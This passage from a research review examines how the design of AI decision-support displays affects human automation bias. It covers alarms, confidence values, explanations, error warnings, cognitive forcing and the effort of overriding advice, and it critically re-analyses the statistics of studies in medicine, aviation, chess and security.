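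| Information and recommendations vs information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Clinicians did better with information and recommendations than with no support, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The difference between having recommendations and having information alone was not statistically significant.

That does not show that the two displays are equally good. Suppose clinicians with information alone are right 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the two ends of the confidence interval gives 1.44 and 3.21, or 59% and 76% correct. The data are consistent with recommendations making almost no difference, but also with an improvement of 16 percentage points, which would matter to injured children. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule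 out anything larger. The clinicians in this study made only 204 decisions with information alone.

It is also doubtful how much of the improvement came from the recommendations, because clinicians often made up their minds before seeing them.

| Support | Correct when final answer came during the report | Correct when final answer came after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information alone | 55% | 65% |
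| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Both AI displays were identical until the report ended, yet answers given during the report were right 64% of the time in the condition that later showed a recommendation and 55% in the other. The recommendation had not yet appeared, so it could not have improved those answers. Some clinicians replaced a wrong early answer after seeing a recommendation, which would remove it from the answers counted during the report and raise the measured accuracy of the rest. But they did this only 16 times in 408 decisions, too few to explain the whole gap. Chance or a different mix of cases probably contributed.

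The same timing limits what the experiment reveals about wrong recommendations. Of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, clinicians had moved on before it appeared in 31. In the other 71, they gave the wrong answer 34 times. They had already chosen that answer in 26 of those cases, and they switched to it or first chose it after seeing the recommendation in only eight. The recommendations may have caused more than eight errors, because clinicians might have reconsidered some of the 26 if the AI had not agreed with them. The results are reassuring about recommendations that arrive late, when experts already have an opinion, but provide little evidence about those that arrive first.

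### Exploring the evidence without a recommendation

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested "hypothesis-driven" support, in which the AI helps people explore the evidence and alternative interpretations but does not recommend an answer. The 290 participants, recruited online in Britain, looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Some worked without AI, some used the hypothesis-driven AI, some received only recommendations, and others received recommendations with explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. The AI was 70% accurate.

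Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but participants with hypothesis-driven support took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation.

The groups did differ in their criterion (c), which here measures how readily people said that a theme was present, not how readily they accepted the AI's output. Without AI it was about 1.16, so participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The hypothesis-driven design lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. For someone with a d′ of 1, the plain recommendation's reduction from 1.16 to 0.97 means recognising 32% of real themes instead of 25%, and wrongly reporting 7% of absent ones instead of 5%.

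Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because a test of accuracy alone would not reveal it. They give the example of a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to name a suspect when a computer has suggested one. More false accusations would do serious harm there, but the shift is not necessarily a move away from good judgment. The recommendations moved participants towards zero, the neutral point. If the AI reported themes as present more often than participants would have on their own, following some of its advice would be enough to produce the same shift.

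The evidence that the hypothesis-driven design avoids the shift is also weaker than it looks. The estimates for that design and for plain recommendations differ by 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. As with the trauma results, one estimate being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ.

Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle did better, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise does not protect against the shift. But the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to professionals who have years of practice and face real consequences.

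### What happens after the advice ends

All of these experiments measured the decision that the advice was about. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a chess experiment that also measured the decisions that followed. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI named the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told players that the moment was critical. In the rest, players had no help.

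Telling players which move to make improved their play most at the critical moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Telling them only that the position was critical helped less at first but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. The simple warning gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players got less from the warning, presumably because knowing that a good move existed didn't help them much if they couldn't find it.

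The researchers attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a broken train of thought, and one player admitted having become lazy and stopped calculating. Players may also make mistakes because a strong chess program's moves lead to positions they don't understand. A player in an unfamiliar position needs to know the plan behind the move, while one who has stopped thinking needs a reason to start again.

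The AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment did not test whether players would catch a bad move, but it shows that even a correct recommendation can have a drawback. The same could happen to a pilot who carries out a correct instruction without understanding the fault and then has to handle what follows without help. Unlike a chess move, though, the right response to a known fault is often a practised procedure, which leaves the pilot in a familiar situation.

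### When is a command worth the risk?

The icing results suggest that commands can do more harm than status reports when they are wrong, while the vehicle study found that recommendations save time and improve decisions when most of them are right. Which display is better therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. Take two imaginary displays:

| Display | Cases mishandled when the alert is right | Cases mishandled when the alert is wrong |
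|---|---|---|
| Status | 15% | 50% |
| Command | 5% | 80% |

If 100 of 1,000 alerts are wrong, operators with the status display mishandle 135 right alerts and 50 wrong ones, or 185 in total. With the command display, they mishandle 45 right alerts and 80 wrong ones, or 125 in total. If 300 alerts are wrong, the totals are 255 with the status display and 275 with the command display, so operators mishandle fewer alerts with the status display.

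More generally, let *e* be the share of alerts that are wrong. Let *a* be the reduction in mishandled cases that the command display brings when the alert is right, and *b* the increase when it is wrong. Let *A* and *B* be the costs of mishandling a right alert and a wrong one. The command display is better when

(1 − e) × a × A > e × b × B

so the two displays are equally good when

e = aA / (aA + bB)

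Here *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.30. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the command display is better as long as fewer than 25% of alerts are wrong. If mishandling a wrong alert is five times as harmful, as it might be when the mistake is shutting down the only working engine, the limit falls to about 6%.

Time pressure favors commands because it makes status reports harder to use. Suppose rushed operators mishandle 45% of right alerts with the status display, instead of 15%. Then *a* rises to 0.40, and the command display is better until 57% of alerts are wrong if mistakes on right and wrong alerts are equally serious, or 21% if a mistake on a wrong alert is five times as serious. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for stalls for this reason. INSEAD Knowledge gives a similar example, a collision warning that tells a pilot to change course at once. The same aircraft could use commands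 for those emergencies and status reports for faults that develop slowly.

These limits assume that people respond to each alert in the same way however often the system is wrong, which is unlikely. They also ignore what happens after the alert. The chess results suggest that following a correct command could cause operators to mishandle something later. If that happened in 5% of cases, the command display's advantage on right alerts would shrink from 10 percentage points to 5. The command display would then be better only if fewer than about 14% of alerts were wrong, assuming that mistakes on right and wrong alerts were equally serious and there was no unusual time pressure.

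## Do confidence values, explanations and warnings about AI error help?

An operator who knows that a system is wrong 10% of the time still can't tell whether a particular alert is wrong. Designers have tried to help by showing a confidence value for each alert, explaining the alert, or warning operators that the system makes mistakes.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has extra levels, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms on people who did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. The likelihood alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily increase the demands on it.

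Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with different numbers of levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders for chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that the alarm system flagged as faulty. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and every version of the system flagged 68. After the students practised with feedback, the researchers told them how often each kind of alert was true. Students lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault.

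| Alarm system | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-level | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-level | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-level | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

(The level missing from each row is green, for a normal container.)

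The students could not inspect the containers, so they had no way to tell a true yellow alert from a false one. Assuming they acted on true and false alerts of the same colour equally often, those with the binary alarm acted on 56% of both true and false alerts. With three levels, they acted on 60% of true alerts and 27% of false ones, and with four levels, 70% and 23%. Discernment (d′) therefore rose from zero with the binary alarm to about 0.9 with three levels and 1.3 with four. All of this discernment came from the machine, because the colours showed a distinction that the binary alarm did not.

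Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer needless repairs with both likelihood alarms, but no significant reduction in missed faults, which they consider the more serious error for safety.

The fourth level, amber, helped because it separated out a group of yellow alerts that nearly everyone was willing to ignore. It would not have helped an ideal decision-maker. Both mistakes carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Anyone who followed that policy would have made about 17 mistakes in response to alerts with either likelihood alarm. By the same estimate as before, the students made about 22 with three levels and 18 with four.

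Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated yellow as green, turning the four-level alarm into a binary one with a higher threshold. If so, designers could get the same result by raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm. An alarm that combined the red and amber alerts would go off 34 times, about 23 of them correctly. A student who always obeyed it would also make about 17 mistakes. But it would stay silent for six faults that the four-level alarm marked in yellow. An operator with access to raw data might have caught some of those after a yellow alert.

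### When does a confidence value help?

Pilots and security analysts can usually check an alert, so a confidence value can also help them decide which alerts to check. To be useful for this, the value has to be lower when the system is wrong.

Suppose that a system produces 100 alerts, 20 of them wrong, and that the operator has time to check 40 against the raw data. Assume that a check always reveals an error. Here are three imaginary displays:

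| Confidence display | Wrong alerts among the 40 checked | Wrong alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "80%" on every alert | 8, on average | 12 |
| "Low" on 40 alerts, including 17 of the wrong ones | 17 | 3 |
| "Low" on 40 alerts, including 2 of the wrong ones | 2 | 18 |

The first display is accurate, since 80% of the alerts are right, but it gives the operator no reason to check one alert instead of another. The second leads the operator to check most of the wrong alerts. The third is worse than showing no confidence value, because it gives wrong alerts high confidence and the operator spends the available time checking alerts that are mostly right.

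McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that pilots who know only an aid's overall reliability have difficulty deciding when to follow it. They tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle in-flight icing, the problem in Sarter and Schroeder's earlier experiment. Their display continually updated the aid's confidence and showed how it had changed over time. Pilots' trust matched the aid's performance better with this display than when they knew only its overall reliability.

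Showing how an aid's confidence changes over time can give operators information that a single value can't. If the aid's confidence that there is ice on the tail falls from 90% to 55% after the pilot starts the recovery for a tailplane stall, the pilot has a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. But this works only if confidence tends to fall when the diagnosis is wrong. Even when operators' trust better matches the aid's reliability, they may not reject more of its wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays that people can see an AI's probabilities and still combine them badly with their own judgment.

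### Four ways to explain a security alert

An explanation gives the operator reasons for an alert, with or without a confidence value. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation, counting a confidence display as one of them. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation, and participants could also see details such as the network addresses involved and related events. Two senior analysts had confirmed the correct answers beforehand.

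The confidence display used bars and shading to show how likely the AI's conclusion was. The written rationale explained in two or three sentences how an observation led to a conclusion. The counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the alert having a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals also had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let participants open a written rationale. Each participant saw four alerts in each of the four styles.

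| Explanation | Correct decisions | Decisions changed after reading it | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 12% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 18% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 19% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 23% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Participants made 96 decisions with each style and got about 62 right with the confidence display and 79 with the hybrid. The hybrid and the counterfactual were significantly better than the other two styles, but not significantly different from each other.

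These results do not show that any explanation helped people catch the AI's errors, because Rajhans does not separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. If the AI was right 80% of the time, a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 80%, almost the same as the average with the hybrid. A persuasive explanation could therefore have raised accuracy while making people accept more errors. The experiment also had no condition with recommendations but no explanations, so it can rank the four styles but cannot show whether they were better than no explanation.

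The changed decisions are ambiguous for the same reason. Rajhans calls the changes made with the hybrid "justified", but the measure counts any change from an initial judgment after reading the explanation, even if a convincing rationale led someone to abandon a correct judgment. The paper also reports that "trust calibration" rose from 54.2 with the confidence display to 77.9 with the hybrid. That score came from a questionnaire about trust in automation, which cannot show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

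In the study, 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely looked at the details. Participants read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. They spent longer on the counterfactuals, and one participant called these the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the design advice drawn from the study as preliminary because the sample was small.

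### Do explanations expose errors or make them more convincing?

Research outside security has produced mixed results. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the experiments, Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 participants several kinds of explanation for an AI's advice on chemotherapy prescriptions. None of them significantly improved participants' ability to detect wrong advice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI.

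An average close to zero could mean that explanations do little, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others. Researchers cited in Romeo and Conti's review disagree about which effect to expect. Vered and colleagues argue that people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is trustworthy, whether or not its advice is right. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to people's mental load and made it harder for them to process the information. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose 731 participants solved mazes, argue that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easy to use and the task is hard. In a large maze, for instance, checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

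These accounts are compatible if people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance, in the operator's view, that the alert is wrong, *L* the loss from following a wrong alert, and *C* the cost of a check that would reveal the error. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose following a wrong security alert wastes 300 seconds and an analyst thinks 10% of alerts are wrong. Checking an alert is then worth up to 30 seconds, so the analyst will reasonably skip a check that takes 45. An explanation that identifies the suspicious address and links to its entry on the threat list might cut the check to 15 seconds, which makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation also sounds so convincing that the analyst now puts the chance of error at 4%, a check is worth only 12 seconds, and the analyst will still skip it and miss the error.

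This suggests an explanation should point to evidence the operator can inspect, instead of adding reasons the operator has to take on trust. It may also help explain why neither short nor long explanations are reliably better. Jacobs and colleagues found that explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong, while Cecil and colleagues' results suggest that long ones can overwhelm people. Extra detail is useful only if it makes an error easier to find.

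The security study fits this account only loosely. A counterfactual identifies a fact that the recommendation depends on, which should make checking easier. Participants were more accurate with counterfactuals than with written rationales, but they also took longer and reported a higher workload. They may have done more checking because each check was easier, or the counterfactuals may have been harder to understand.

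Even when an explanation is easy to check, checking it won't reveal an error in the evidence it cites. If a threat list wrongly includes a harmless address, an analyst who checks the list will find the address there, and the alert will seem correct. Similarly, checking a gauge won't reveal a faulty sensor if the same sensor feeds the alarm.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning about AI error is much easier to add than an explanation. Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments with a made-up disease. Participants looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had the disease. The correct answer depended on which colour was more common. For the first 60 images, a label above the tissue gave an AI's diagnosis. The label was wrong on ten images, all with the same 60:40 split between the two colours. Participants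 then classified 25 more images without the AI.

The researchers gave each warning once, before the 60 images. The first experiment had 175 university students in three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy. The actual error rate was 16.7%. The second experiment had 198 online participants. Everyone read that AI recommendations can reduce human error, but the warned group also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment, with 243 participants, repeated this comparison and added a group that worked without AI throughout.

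The table shows how often participants accepted the AI's wrong labels and, for comparison, how often they rejected its correct labels on the mirror-image samples, where the other colour had the 60% majority. d′ and c are estimates from these averages.

| Experiment and message | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 5% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
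| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, students who read that the AI was "20% wrong" followed fewer than half as many wrong labels as those who read nothing about its accuracy. The difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted images, because the uninformed group followed the AI more as the task went on while the "20% wrong" group stayed cautious. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The results were in that direction, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant (p = 0.997 in the second half).

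The general warning reduced errors on wrongly labelled images by over 40% in the second experiment but by less than 10% in the third, where its effect while the AI was on was not significant. Both experiments used the same wording, so the best estimate combines them. Across both, participants followed about 32% of wrong labels without the warning and 24% with it. That is a useful reduction for one sentence, but turning off the AI reduced errors far more, as people working without the AI in the third experiment got only 4% of the same images wrong.

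The AI still had some influence on participants after the researchers turned it off. In the second experiment, participants who had not read the warning misclassified about 28% of later images of the kind the AI had got wrong, compared with 14% for those who had read it. In the third, the figures were 24% without the warning, 15% with it, and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group misclassified significantly more images than the group without AI. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. Participants also tended to classify new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the same direction as the AI's earlier errors, and the warnings had no significant effect on this.

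### Better discrimination or general distrust?

If a warning only makes people distrust the AI, they should reject more correct labels as well as more wrong ones. In the first two experiments, the warned groups rejected many more wrong labels and few or no additional correct ones, so both discernment and caution increased. In the third, participants became slightly more cautious but no more discerning. This is some evidence that warnings can improve discernment, though not consistently.

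Even that improvement may have come from general distrust. The task was easy enough that people could usually tell whether a label was right by comparing the colours. If a warning made them suspicious of every label, they would check more images, accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones. In a harder task, where a second look doesn't show whether the advice is right, the same suspicion would also make them reject good advice. The first two experiments may show that a warning can prompt people to use an ability they already have, but they give little reason to expect a warning to help a radiologist interpret a faint shadow.

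Participants' answers afterwards suggest they did not need the warning to learn how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed the most wrong labels. Knowing that a system is sometimes wrong does not tell people which labels to question. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned participants reported almost the same trust in medical AI (6.2 and 6.3 out of 9).

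Other studies also suggest that the effect of a warning depends on the task. According to Romeo and Conti, Kupfer and colleagues found that people choosing job candidates checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly when told about possible system errors, but that stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Vicente and Matute report that participants in a study by Vered and colleagues followed an AI's errors despite being warned that its advice could be wrong. Skitka's "Verify" prompt also failed, in a task where students had to look away from a moving target to read the gauges, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants had no other task and the tissue was directly below the label.

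Warnings can also make people reject a sound system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when explicitly warned about bias. If an alert system is nearly always right, a warning that even slightly increases rejections could do more harm than good. Suppose 2% of alerts are wrong, and a warning cuts acceptance of wrong alerts from 32% to 24% but raises rejection of correct ones from 3% to 5%. In 1,000 alerts, operators would accept one or two fewer wrong alerts and reject about 20 more correct ones.

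## Does it matter when the alert appears and how much work an override takes?

Designers can change when an alert appears, or what a person has to do to reject it, without changing its content. For example, a system that diagnoses engine faults can show its diagnosis immediately, so the pilot already knows it when reading the gauges. It can also withhold the diagnosis until the pilot has read the gauges and entered their own, or show it only when the pilot asks.

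Designers can't always choose freely among these sequences. A pilot can't assess a fire they haven't noticed, so the alert usually has to come first. The system can still wait to suggest a cause or remedy.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give the first piece of information too much weight in a later judgment. A pilot who has just read "No. 1 engine on fire" may take an ambiguous reading on the No. 1 gauge as confirmation. If the pilot commits to a diagnosis before seeing the alert, that diagnosis can become the anchor. This offers some protection against a wrong alert, but it can also make a correct one easier to dismiss.

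*First Impressions* (2026) tested whether order matters when shoppers see an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary influenced their opinions more when it came before the reviews than when it came after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. An opinion about a product can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis can, so the experiment doesn't show that order causes mistakes.

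When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure that influence as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 20%, and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate. Moving towards a machine's answer is therefore not a mistake in itself. People typically give advice less weight than this, about 0.3.

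### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. Doctors used it before AI advice became common, for example by working through a checklist or pausing before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment that later work builds on.

Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait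 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

| Measure | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those meals. But participants also made less use of the AI when it was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, as the last row (calculated from the first two) shows. By the earlier measures, discernment (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and caution (c) from about −0.5 to −0.2.

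The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one sequence. It also doesn't show why they worked. The 30-second wait, for example, might have helped because people formed their own answer, or just because they had more time to look at the picture.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but were not significantly less willing to use them (3.62 and 3.78) or less trusting of the AI (3.72 and 3.91). People who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when the AI was wrong, but that could reflect differences between the people as well as between the designs.

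Forcing may also help some people more than others. With forcing, 11% of participants who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong, compared with 2% without it. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone.

### When people keep their own wrong answers

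People who answer before seeing an AI's answer may hold on to their own when they shouldn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles. Participants gave their own answer, could change it after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these puzzles, participants would have done much better by always adopting its answer.

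The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they switched to a conflicting one from the AI. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have a 37% chance at 4 and a 25% chance at 5. This tendency protects people from the AI's errors only if their confident answers are usually right. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether showing it first would have worked better.

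Concern about appearances can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in a condition designed to raise such concerns followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, while their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. At those rates, the extra rejections would lower their accuracy by about 2.7 points. An interface that records a person's first answer and shows colleagues every change might raise the same concern. By contrast, keeping the AI's result on file seemed to push radiologists towards agreeing with it.

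### Two sequences compared in a trial with doctors

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the sequences directly in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI their answers and revised them after seeing its analysis.

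The doctors who used the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The doctors who answered first had averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

Answering first also took longer, though the evidence for this is less clear. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors answered first and 631 when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the average for answering first rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant.

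The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), well above the doctors' unaided 75%. With an AI that good, a sequence that gives it more influence will tend to raise scores. The same sequence could do harm with a weaker AI. The overall scores also don't show how each group responded when the AI was wrong.

The trial also showed a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but from the transcripts, those answers appear to have influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor might then take the AI's agreement as independent support when it partly repeats what the doctor typed. Agarwal and colleagues found the same double counting with chest X-rays. A designer could avoid this source of double counting by having the system produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding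 that analysis until the doctor has committed to an answer.

### What should the extra step ask?

A forcing step can require people to do something more specific than give an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, and another had to consider how changing one of its steps would alter the result. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

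The exercise of looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the exercises brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so designers who rely on users' preferences may choose the less effective safeguard.

People also need enough evidence to form a judgment worth recording. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* describes an experiment in which giving participants information the AI had used to generate its recommendations improved their performance and reduced over-reliance. Forcing a plant operator to name a fault before seeing the system's diagnosis is unlikely to help if the relevant readings are hidden on another screen.

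### Output on request

Some clinicians already consult AI only when they are in doubt. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of melanoma detection, highly experienced clinicians described asking for the AI's opinion when they were still unsure after their own assessment. They compared this to asking a colleague, though they disagreed about whether the AI was more or less expert than they were.

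When people judge a case first and request the AI's output only if they are unsure, the AI can't influence their first judgment, and consulting it takes extra time only in doubtful cases. But people don't ask for help with mistakes they are confident about. If a clinician misjudges ten moles and feels unsure about four of them, even a perfect AI could correct only those four mistakes. Output on request therefore suits second opinions better than alarms, which have to reach people who don't know that anything is wrong.

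### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues examined whether experts drop correct judgments for wrong AI output, and whether time pressure makes this more common. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other pathology staff member. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience.

Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen, marks on the cells it had detected, and examples to explain its reasoning. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working program that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

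The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells. Experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong answer in 29.

The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted judgments, including many where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert's first judgment was already wrong. If the expert had been right at first and the AI wrong in only 140 of the 560 judgments, the experts would have abandoned their correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 27% of those cases.

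An expert could also make this error without accepting the AI's estimate. Suppose the true value is 30%, the expert's first estimate is 30% and the AI's is 16%. An expert who moves halfway ends at 23%, which is on the wrong side of the line. The experts typically moved about that far. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring, but these weights are close to the 0.5 that they cite as generally rational. The experts' estimates were also more accurate with AI, as their average error without a countdown fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

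Experts dropped correct judgments equally often with and without the time pressure of a countdown (19 of 280 judgments in each condition). But the countdown increased the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, and a related measure of how far they moved towards the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

The paper also concludes that time pressure made these errors worse, because final estimates averaged 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This evidence is weaker because each average comes from only 19 judgments, which varied so much that a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance.

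More experienced experts moved less towards the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their first estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI moved further towards it.

It is hard to say how much of this the AI caused, because no group repeated the task without AI. Unaided estimates were off by about 14 points on average, so some would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second viewing anyway. That could account for some of the 38 errors and some of the 29 corrections. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when experts answer immediately before seeing AI output, because these experts gave their first estimates two weeks earlier and saw the AI's estimate from the start of the second round.

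### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

A person may notice an error and still let it through because correcting it takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The screen showed each figure with the table it came from and asked whether it was correct. Everyone could accept a figure by marking it "Correct". To reject one, half the participants only had to mark it "Incorrect", while the other half also had to enter the right value.

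The researchers analysed the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. People who had to enter the right value missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

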